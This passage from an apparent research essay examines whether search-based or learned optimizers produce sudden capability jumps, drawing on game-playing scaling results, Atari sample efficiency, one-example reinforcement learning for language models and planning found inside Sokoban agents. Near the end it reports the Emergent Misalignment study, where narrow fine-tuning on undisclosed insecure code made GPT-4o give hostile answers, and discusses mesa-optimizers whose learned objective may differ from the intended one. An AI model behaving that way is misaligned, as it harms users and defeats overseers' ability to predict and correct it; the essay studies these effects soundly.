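An ordinary power law would still miss the flat stretch at the start, but the amount of compute at which that stretch ended rose predictably with board size. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for any improvement over random play by about 4, and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones well. Researchers who want to predict when a language model will pass a difficult exam seldom have a comparable series of smaller exams that differ only in size.

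Taking the best result from many runs also smooths the curve, because it leaves out runs where the model stalled or learned late. Jones's result is therefore good evidence of what a given amount of compute can achieve in Hex, but weaker evidence of how steadily any one training run will improve. Jones also warned that the smoothness might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

A steady rise in Elo can still look sudden to an opponent. Take a program that starts 800 points below some human champion and gains 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute:

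| Compute | Rating relative to the champion | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −800 | 1 percent |
| 10 | −300 | 15 percent |
| 100 | +200 | 76 percent |
| 1,000 | +700 | 98 percent |

Someone who looked only at results against the champion would see the score rise by 61 points in one step. Exact-match scoring has a similar effect on language models' results. Further gains in the program's strength then barely change the score against the champion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines might keep improving over many orders of magnitude of compute, but beyond a certain strength they can already beat any human.

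### Exchanging training for search

Jones's main curves show how performance changes with training compute, so they test the whole AlphaZero method. A more direct test of Millidge's claim is to keep the trained network fixed and vary only its search. Jones did this on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. As the tree grew, each network's rating rose slowly at first, then faster, then levelled off. Some doublings of search therefore raised the rating more than earlier doublings had, but the change was gradual.

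Jones also found that training and search could replace each other at a fairly constant rate. With ten times the training compute, a player needed about 15 times less test-time compute to reach the same strength, down to a tree with a single node. For example, a player that searches 150 nodes per move would be about as strong as one that searches 10 but has had ten times the training. If ten times the training adds 500 points, this rate implies that ten times the search adds roughly 425 on the steep part of the curve.

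Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than training. On reflection, Jones suggested that search needs to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play over every position that might arise. If someone has measured the rate of exchange between training and search, forecasters can test a network with little search and estimate roughly how it would perform with more.

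### Other games and a reversal

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place a piece, rotate a quarter of the board, and try to line up five. They repeated each training run six times. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, and of training compute, until the agents approached perfect play. The compute exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute. The slope was steeper in Hex, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why.

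The agreement between the two games is surprising because Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most 7. By the depth formula, ten times the compute lets a program that examines every branch search about 1.2 turns deeper in Connect Four but only 0.4 in Pentago. If depth alone determined strength, Pentago players should have gained much less than Connect Four players. A likely reason they didn't is that a trained network directs the search to a few sensible moves, so the number of legal moves matters less. Part of the compute also went into longer training and bigger networks. Neumann and Gros also found that the networks' loss poorly predicted how playing strength would scale.

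The smooth pattern doesn't hold in every game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in Checkers and the African game Oware, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then abruptly began to fall. In both games, players remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks predicted these late positions better than smaller ones, but predicted the opening worse. During training, the largest network learned about the opening and then partly forgot it. Neumann and Gros suggest that this caused the fall in ratings, but removing late positions from the training data was not enough to fix it.

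This is a sudden break in a trend, but a downward one. The number of simulations stayed at 300 per move, so the break came from the learned part of a hybrid system. An unguided search could have handled those late positions easily.

### One chess network with five amounts of search

More recent evidence comes from chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Braun then tested the finished network against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with different amounts of search:

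| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Above 100 simulations, each tenfold increase raised the program's rating by less than the one before, so there was no jump in this range. The gains may shrink slightly less steeply than these results suggest, because at the two largest budgets the program ran several simulations in parallel to save time, which makes each one less well informed. In a test at 1,000 simulations, running 16 at once lowered the rating by about 45 points. Draws may also hold down the ratings near the top. At 100,000 simulations, 56 of 100 games against the stronger version of Stockfish were draws.

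In a separate test with smaller steps, the network played a fixed opponent and scored 32 percent with 200 simulations, 54 percent with 400, 58 percent with 600, 66 percent with 1,000 and 75 percent with 1,600. The first increase was by far the largest, but individual comparisons were noisy, so it is weak evidence of a jump. Braun put more weight on the overall trend of about 81 points per doubling.

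Even while the same network's strength rises steadily with more search, much can change in individual positions. Its preferred move after 600 simulations matched its preferred move after 10,000 in 72.4 percent of positions, so more search would have changed the move in over a quarter of them. Presumably some of those changes replaced one good move with another, while others turned a loss into a win. Braun also found that extra search helped most in contested positions where the search had begun to favour a few moves. It helped little where the game was already decided or the simulations remained spread over many moves.

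### Switching search on

The first 100 simulations added 798 points in Braun's test, so the move from no search to some search looks like the real jump. Ruoss and colleagues provide two more examples. They ran a tournament between chess programs that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each took part in three versions:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
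|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The policy version plays the move the network gives the highest probability. The value version evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, so it already looks one turn ahead. With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gained 693 points over its policy version and Leela gained 566.

AlphaGo Zero shows a much larger difference. After 40 days of training, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and with search at five seconds per move, the program was rated 5,185. Search took it from slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144) to far above the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in 2016 (3,739). The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, although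 nobody played enough games to check that.

These large gains require no new training, but they take far more computation. A network without search evaluates the current position once, and a search with one simulation would play the network's first choice, so going from no search to 400 simulations is roughly a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. The gain per doubling is about 80 points for AlphaZero and 65 for Leela. Braun's network gained about 120 points per doubling over the first 100 simulations, compared with about 81 in the later trend.

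AlphaGo Zero probably gained about 150 rating points per doubling of search. This assumes about 20,000 simulations in five seconds, based on the earlier training run, where 1,600 took about 0.4 seconds. The final network was larger and presumably slower, which would make the gain a little higher. Ratings in Go and chess aren't directly comparable, but none of these figures suggests a sharp break as test-time compute increases. Jones's curves, which start from a single node, include the intermediate amounts of search and are S-shaped over that range.

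Plotted against training compute or time, the gain from search appears as a sudden jump, because switching search on requires no more training and might take only a minute. Someone who had tested only AlphaGo Zero's raw network would have badly underestimated how well it could play with search. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by testing a system with at least as much search as anyone is likely to give it, or by measuring performance at several search budgets and extending the trend. Testing only with no search and with the full amount would show the jump but not how performance changed in between.

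Testing with little search can also understate the difference between two networks. Braun trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The larger network's lead grew from 176 points with 25 simulations each to 258 points with 250 each, so improvements in learning and in search can reinforce each other in a hybrid.

Using the same computation better can also produce a jump. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish that used roughly the same total time. One spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, while the other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position and could divide that time freely among the moves. The first reached an Elo rating of 2711 and the second 2935. On a plot of rating against thinking time, this 224-point gain would appear as a jump at roughly the same compute.

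### How far a network gets without searching

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much of a strong engine's search a network could learn. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in them, and trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached 2299 in the tournament without any explicit search. That is about level with Leela's policy network and 171 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Smaller versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters reached 2025 and 2259, respectively.

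The largest transformer also achieved a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs on the same website. Ratings depend on the group of players they are measured against, so the 2895 doesn't mean that the transformer was stronger than AlphaZero with search.

Ruoss and colleagues note that their comparison between programs has many caveats. Some programs received the full history of the game while the transformers saw only the current position, and the training methods differed. The transformers' play also involved some search. When several moves looked almost certain to win, the transformers sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all of them looked at least 99 percent winning. The comparison is therefore better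 evidence that a network can absorb much of what search provides than of exactly how much.

The transformer was more than 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that taught it. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to take a network much beyond its teacher, and so has little potential to produce unknown capabilities quickly. This supports Millidge's view of amortized agents that learn from a fixed set of solutions, but it doesn't apply to AlphaZero's loop, in which each better network helps produce a better teacher.

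Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, got further with a design suited to the chessboard. Their network reached a rating of 2347 while evaluating each position only once, and used about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' largest model. They trained it on games that an earlier network had played using search. A network trained this way can reach in a single pass a strength that once required hundreds of simulations.

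Monroe and Chalmers also describe a position that shows a limit of search. In a computer tournament, a program using one of their networks was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break through. Their largest network put the chance of a draw at 76 percent and found the only move that held the position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its advantage at +7, where +3 normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers chose this case because it was striking, so it can't show how often search fails in this way. But it does show that a very large search can still produce a wrong evaluation when it scores positions incorrectly and doesn't look far enough ahead to find the evidence against those scores.

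### What exact rules and a clear goal hide

In these games, a direct optimizer is more predictable than Millidge's argument suggests. The gain from doubling the search changes gradually and usually shrinks at high budgets. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that two kinds of trained agent for 9×9 Go became stronger as they ran more simulations. But board games are unusually favourable to both search and smooth curves.

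The rules give the program a perfect model of what each move will do. Elsewhere, as Millidge noted, errors in a planner's forecasts compound. If a program planning a business negotiation predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a twenty-step forecast is entirely right only 36 percent of the time. Looking further ahead then helps less, which makes a sudden gain from search alone less likely. If developers found a much better model of the world, forecasts would stay accurate further ahead, and abilities might then rise quickly without any increase in search.

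Chess games also end in a definite result, and Braun's project shows what can happen when too many are cut off before reaching one. To save computation, an earlier version of the program searched the late part of long games only lightly and left those positions out of the main training data. The network became bad at finishing won games, so more games reached the maximum length, and the program had to substitute its own estimate for the result. At worst, more than a third of the training positions were labeled with these estimates, and the errors in them made the network even worse. Play recovered after Braun restored full search in the endgame and made several other changes. In an open-ended task with no final score, every label might be an estimate, and the training loop that made AlphaZero strong could amplify mistakes.

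These two differences suggest that search will often help less outside games. Other differences could make its gains less regular. Performance in a game can't exceed perfect play, and a player's rating reflects thousands of decisions, some of which benefit from a little more search and some from a lot. This variety smooths the average, as it did in the invented set of 1,000 positions.

Some important tasks depend on finding one thing, such as a flaw in a particular piece of software. Partial progress may be worth nothing, and one success may be enough. A program's chance of success could stay near zero through several tenfold increases in search and then rise steeply with the next. A smooth rating curve in Hex or chess is not evidence against such a jump.

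## Large gains from small amounts of data

More search usually improves a game program smoothly, and training sometimes improves a network abruptly. Neither finding settles Millidge's conclusion, because it concerns sudden jumps from very little data. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* supports that conclusion with his chess example, in which search needs only the rules but an amortized player needs millions of games. He infers that amortized methods gain little performance from a given amount of data (poor sample efficiency), and that direct optimizers could in theory become superhuman with hardly any data.

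### What the chess comparison leaves out

The rules of chess can replace a lot of data because they act as a perfect simulator. A program that knows them can compute the exact result of any move, so it can generate as many positions as it has time to examine. An amortized player that learns from records of old games is limited to the positions in those records. Comparing the two programs is therefore partly a comparison between having a simulator and not having one.

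If both players have the rules, the amortized player can also generate its own data, as AlphaGo Zero's network did through self-play. Millidge notes that AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a program that learned to play video games, rely heavily on amortization. The strongest programs of this kind therefore combine search with learning from a lot of experience.

Outside games, a planner usually has to learn from data what its actions will do. *Learning to Play* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning in games, says methods that learn a model of these effects often need less experience than model-free ones, provided the model predicts well. Video games are a good place to measure this advantage because the agent isn't given the rules.

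### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. That is about 111 minutes of play, roughly the practice time that a professional human tester had. Researchers put the results on a common scale:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the tester. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent that earns 370.6 points scores 12.8. In Seaquest, the same agent scores 0.03. Because a few easy games can dominate the average, researchers often report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

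EfficientZero learns a model of the game, then uses it to search a tree of possible actions before each move. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, introduced BBF, an agent that does no planning. Its network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the best one. They compared the two agents' results after two hours of play:

| | EfficientZero (plans) | BBF (does not plan) |
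|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 1.020 | 1.045 |
| Median | 1.116 | 0.917 |
| Mean | 1.945 | 2.247 |
| Games above the human score | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

EfficientZero and BBF are nearly tied overall. EfficientZero did far better in some games, such as Asterix, and BBF did far better in others, such as Kangaroo. The EfficientZero results come from only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF.

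BBF needs so little play partly because it updates its network eight times for every action it takes, or about 800,000 times in two hours of play. DQN, a well-known earlier agent, made one update for every four actions. Reusing the same experience so heavily can make a network fit its earliest games too closely, so BBF periodically resets part of its network. It also learns to predict how its own internal description of the game will change, and it performs much worse without this extra task. EfficientZero has a very similar task, so both agents may owe much of their efficiency to this kind of prediction rather than to planning.

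*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero and reported that it scored about as well as DQN on these games with a five-hundredth of the play. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF also roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the data. An estimate of how much experience an amortized agent needs, if based on DQN, would have been far too high for BBF. Millidge may still be right about the theoretical limit, but how much data an amortized agent needs depends heavily on how engineers train it.

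In newer results, planning has a modest advantage at most. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the planning agent and reported that it beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, but it practises inside that model during training instead of searching at each move. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reported that an agent without planning had a higher interquartile mean and median than every other method in its comparison, including BBF.

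*NASDAQ* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 0.54 for DreamerV3 and between 0.41 and 0.43 for three agents that learn the values of actions. DreamerV3 may score higher because it practices inside a learned model, but BBF's published score is almost twice DreamerV3's.

These rankings are fragile. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) retested BBF with five runs per game and reported an interquartile mean of 0.84, or 0.96 for a version that combined several networks. BBF's original and retest scores differ by about eight times as much as the original scores of BBF and EfficientZero. The scores don't settle which agent learns faster, but they show that amortized agents don't always need vastly more experience than planners.

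### One problem and two million attempts

After pre-training, its main phase of training, a language model can change a great deal with only a few more examples. In an extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). The model attempted the problem many times, a program checked each final answer, and training made the successful attempts more likely.

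They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model whose developers had already trained it heavily on mathematics. One of their problems asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, although the dataset gives 12.8. These are the model's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and its average over six mathematics tests:

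| Treatment | MATH500 (percent) | Average of six tests (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Training on 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| Training on one geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Training on the sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Sail problem, rewarding any answer in the right format | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, no reward, 20 steps of encouraging varied output | 63.4 | 25.0 |
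| Sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |

Training on one problem improved performance nearly as much as training on 1,209. The gain was also fast. In the sail run, the MATH500 score rose to 53.8 percent after 20 training steps and 69.8 percent after 60, then rose slowly to 74.0 percent by step 1,860. If the score were plotted against the number of distinct training problems, it would appear to jump between zero problems and one.

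But the model generated a lot of data from that problem. It made 1,024 attempts per step, or about 61,000 by step 60 and 1.9 million by step 1,860. Wang and colleagues say that training on one example doesn't save computation and may require more. AlphaGo Zero similarly generated its training data from the rules of Go, on a larger scale. A model can generate any number of graded attempts from a short problem and an automatic checker, though all of them concern the same problem.

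A problem about wind on a sail also seems unlikely to teach a model geometry or number theory, yet the model's scores improved in every branch of mathematics that MATH500 covers. Even before training, the model could nearly solve the problem, answering 12.7 in 58 percent of 128 attempts.

Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The tests require a final answer inside a box, and the untrained model supplied one on only about 60 percent of MATH500 questions, often because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced about four-fifths of the sail problem's gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of its gain on the six-test average. The initial score of 36 percent therefore understated how much mathematics the model knew.

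Other models gained less. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8 to 45.8 percent on MATH500, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2 percent. The gain seems to depend more on what the model had already learned than on the number of new problems.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves its results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. These results make it even less likely that the model learns the subjects from the example, since no single problem could contain much of all three sciences.

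### A few hundred worked solutions

A developer can also train a model to imitate worked solutions. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) did this with 817 problems. The resulting model solved 57.1 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and 94.8 percent on MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. The same starting model, fine-tuned instead on about 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection, scored 6.5 percent on AIME and 59.2 percent on MATH.

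The difference of about 50 points on AIME is between two fine-tuned versions of one model. It shows that a small, carefully chosen set of solutions can be more useful than a large ordinary one. It doesn't measure the gain from the 817 solutions, because that would require the model's score before fine-tuning.

Choosing the set took a lot of data and computation. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then tested much stronger reasoning models on the rest and kept only the problems that those models often failed. The final 817 problems carry information from this whole process.

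Ye and colleagues propose that a model needs only a few examples to learn how to use what it knows, if it already has the relevant knowledge and enough room to reason at length before answering. By their figures, Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as much as all the text used to train Llama 2. Good scores after 817 examples fit this proposal but don't prove it. A test would have to vary the model's earlier knowledge while keeping the examples the same.

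### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Researchers use the word "elicitation" for bringing out an ability that a model already has. A common way to test for it is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If p is its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem looks almost unsolvable when the model gets only one attempt, but the model has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

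Suppose an untrained model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 80 problems on a 100-problem test, and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it always solves 60 of those 80 problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, its expected score rises from 4 to 60. With 256 attempts per problem, its score falls from 80 to 60. Training has made the model far more reliable on those 60 problems without enabling it to solve any new ones.

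Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As k grew, the untrained models caught up with their trained versions. Wang and colleagues cite this result to support their view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning that was already there.

On tests with short answers, success from repeated sampling at large k can overstate what the untrained model understands. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is also of little use to somebody who can't tell which attempt is right. For that person, training that makes the answer reliable is a large practical gain, wherever the gain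 comes from.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. They did little to improve models from other families, which again suggests that the result depends on earlier training.

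Wang and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers support the same conclusion. When they set the checker's answer to the sail problem to 929,725, which the model never guessed, no attempt earned a reward. The score on MATH500 still reached 64.4 percent, about what the model achieved when they only encouraged varied output. When they used 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the score reached 57.0 percent. With the correct answer, 12.7, it reached 73.4 percent. So correct rewards added something, but most of the gain occurred without them.

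Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in an answer where training makes a difference. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The untrained model solved 10.0 percent in one attempt and the trained one 19.3 percent. The researchers then generated answers with the untrained model but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the score to 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain.

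Just forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain. That word contains no mathematical information, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. The other substitutions are harder to interpret. A chess player who let a grandmaster choose one move in every 25 would probably win many more games, but this wouldn't show that the player already had the grandmaster's skill, because a few decisions can account for most of the difference between a strong player and a weak one.

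Zhang and colleagues found some support for this second interpretation. When they used the untrained model's most likely token at the same positions, the score was only 14.7 percent. A sampling method that favours answers to which the untrained model already assigns high probability also brought no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model made some choices that the untrained one normally would not. But it had also lost some variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

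The Atari agents are clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, because BBF starts with random weights and has no existing abilities to bring out. For language models, the best evidence comes from long training on many problems. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. This counts against the view that such training only brings out existing abilities, but it doesn't show that training on one problem, or on 817 solutions, can create a new ability.

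### A broad change that is not a gain in ability

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

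The training made GPT-4o produce hostile text more readily when nobody had asked for it. This is not a capability jump, because the model gained no new abilities. The original GPT-4o could presumably have written a hostile speech for a character in a story. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, traced the change to patterns inside the network that correspond to certain kinds of characters, especially a "toxic" one. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore the model's earlier behaviour. Such a quick reversal would be surprising if the first round of training had built something large and new.

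Emergent misalignment does count against another part of Millidge's argument. He expected an amortized agent's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to stay close to its previous behaviour. But training on a few thousand examples about one subject changed the model's answers on many others, though its abilities stayed roughly the same. An evaluator who tested only for new skills could miss this change.

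### Which data count

Whether these cases refute Millidge depends on what "very little data" includes. Amortized agents can make large gains from very little data if we count only what was added since the last saved copy of the model. Training on one problem doubled a model's score on MATH500, and putting a single solved problem in the prompt produced more than half of that gain without any training. But if we count all the data in the system's history, none of the language-model cases is a counterexample, because each model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The experiments with random rewards, wrong answers and opening words all suggest that this earlier learning accounts for most of the gains.

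The evidence therefore supports the claim about the whole history, at least for broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning, but the support is weaker for narrow skills. BBF started from random weights and reached roughly human level in many Atari games after two hours of play, which is not much data by the standards of Millidge's chess example. The human tester needed about the same amount of practice but also had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, so BBF had far less data over its whole history.

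Safety evaluators usually need to know about data since the last copy, because they test a particular model and want to know how much better somebody could make it. Suppose an evaluator had decided that a score of 60 percent on MATH500 would require extra precautions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36 percent, so it would not have required them, but anyone with one suitable problem and modest computing power could have taken it past 60 percent within 60 training steps. The knowledge behind that gain had accumulated over a long pre-training run, but the evaluator would still have seen a jump.

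Evaluators can guard against this by trying to bring out abilities themselves, with worked examples in the prompt, many attempts per question and a little fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues' forecasts relied on the same effect, since fine-tuning revealed abilities in models that otherwise scored no better than chance. These precautions work best for abilities that people already know how to test, and help much less with abilities nobody has thought to look for, however much of the necessary knowledge the model learned in pre-training.

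## Networks that learn to search, and models that reason before answering

Training might produce a network that searches internally even though nobody programmed it to, so knowing how engineers built a system may not be enough to tell whether it searches. The comparisons so far relied on that knowledge to class BBF as applying a learned function and EfficientZero as searching. Many language models also now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses test-time compute much as a search does. If internal search or written reasoning makes an apparently amortized agent behave like a direct optimizer, Millidge's reassurance applies to fewer systems than it seems to.

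### Search that nobody programmed

Training selects a network for its answers, regardless of how it computes them. The maze agent that receives the floor plan as input and learns from thousands of mazes could pick up rules of thumb, such as heading towards the exit and turning at walls. But searching works in every maze, so training might eventually produce a network that searches.

Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" quotes the paper's definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer. It is nearly the same as a direct optimizer, except that training produced the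 search. Its internal objective may also differ from the one the developer trained it on.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge doubted that a powerful mesa-optimizer could easily form inside a single pass through a network, because a search repeats steps and follows branches. The networks he had in mind run through a fixed number of layers without looping back. He said he was uncertain about this and thought larger networks or new designs might change the answer.

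A network with a fixed number of layers can still search, but only so far. In the nine-room maze, a network could mark the exit and then have each layer mark every room next to a marked one. The first layer would mark room 8, the second room 7 and the third room 4, so a walker in room 1 should go to room 4 rather than room 2. This search needs three layers and no loop. By the same method, a route of 100 moves would need about 100 layers.

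One reader of Millidge's post objected that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer requires. Another argued that language models imitate purposeful people so well that they must do something close to search in each forward pass. A third replied that a network could learn habits that look purposeful without searching. This is hard to settle from behaviour alone, so the best evidence comes from agents whose internal workings researchers have examined.

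### A puzzle agent that stops to think

Most of that evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train an agent on 900,000 game levels, without giving it a model of the game or a search program. The agent's network keeps a memory from one move to the next, and the best version runs three layers three times before each move. The researchers judged planning by the agent's behavior, regardless of the mechanism.

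The agent solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84 percent for an earlier agent designed to simulate future moves. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on levels with four. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. Standing still reveals nothing new about the level, so the gain must come from further computation on the same picture, though the result doesn't show what that computation is.

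A programmed search still solved more of the hardest levels when given more time. A deeper version of the agent solved 80 percent of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small learned network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of agent and studied it with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to extract one fact from the numbers inside a network. Their most useful probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. It predicted at least 90 percent of these pushes 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary level takes only 30 steps, so the network often represents its whole solution in advance.

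A probe can detect information that the network contains but never uses. To test whether the agent uses the plan it represents, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers to represent a different push. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in about 49 percent of cases, and it mostly resisted changes that would obviously have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without such a mistake, the figure rose to about 82 percent. The represented plan therefore helps determine what the agent does.

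The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before it could move removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions for which waiting was penalized less than walking, the agents replaced much of the circling with waiting. Reward training had apparently taught the agent to gain time to compute before making a move it couldn't undo.

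### Is the agent searching?

A plan doesn't have to come from a search, and the researchers disagree about whether this one does. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no place where the network stored the value of a plan. The thinking time the network needed for a level also didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

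Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Using similar probes, they saw the agent build plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first planned a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked.

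The researchers also built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's plan to favour the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. Altering the planned routes for boxes was harder and succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases. These experiments are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples that look like evaluation to a human observer.

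In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's learned weights encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. The network uses these weights to extend a plan square by square from both ends. When a plan runs into a problem, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can form.

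This network therefore builds and repairs plans with a partial model that it learned from rewards alone. Nobody has shown that it compares complete plans by a score, which the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. Its search is also modest. Waiting six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and waiting more than sixteen made it slightly worse. A programmed tree search would normally keep improving for much longer.

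Millidge doubted that networks could search without looping. Guez and colleagues' network can loop, so the Sokoban results mostly fit his expectation. However, Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory. The clearest test of a fixed-depth network comes from chess.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

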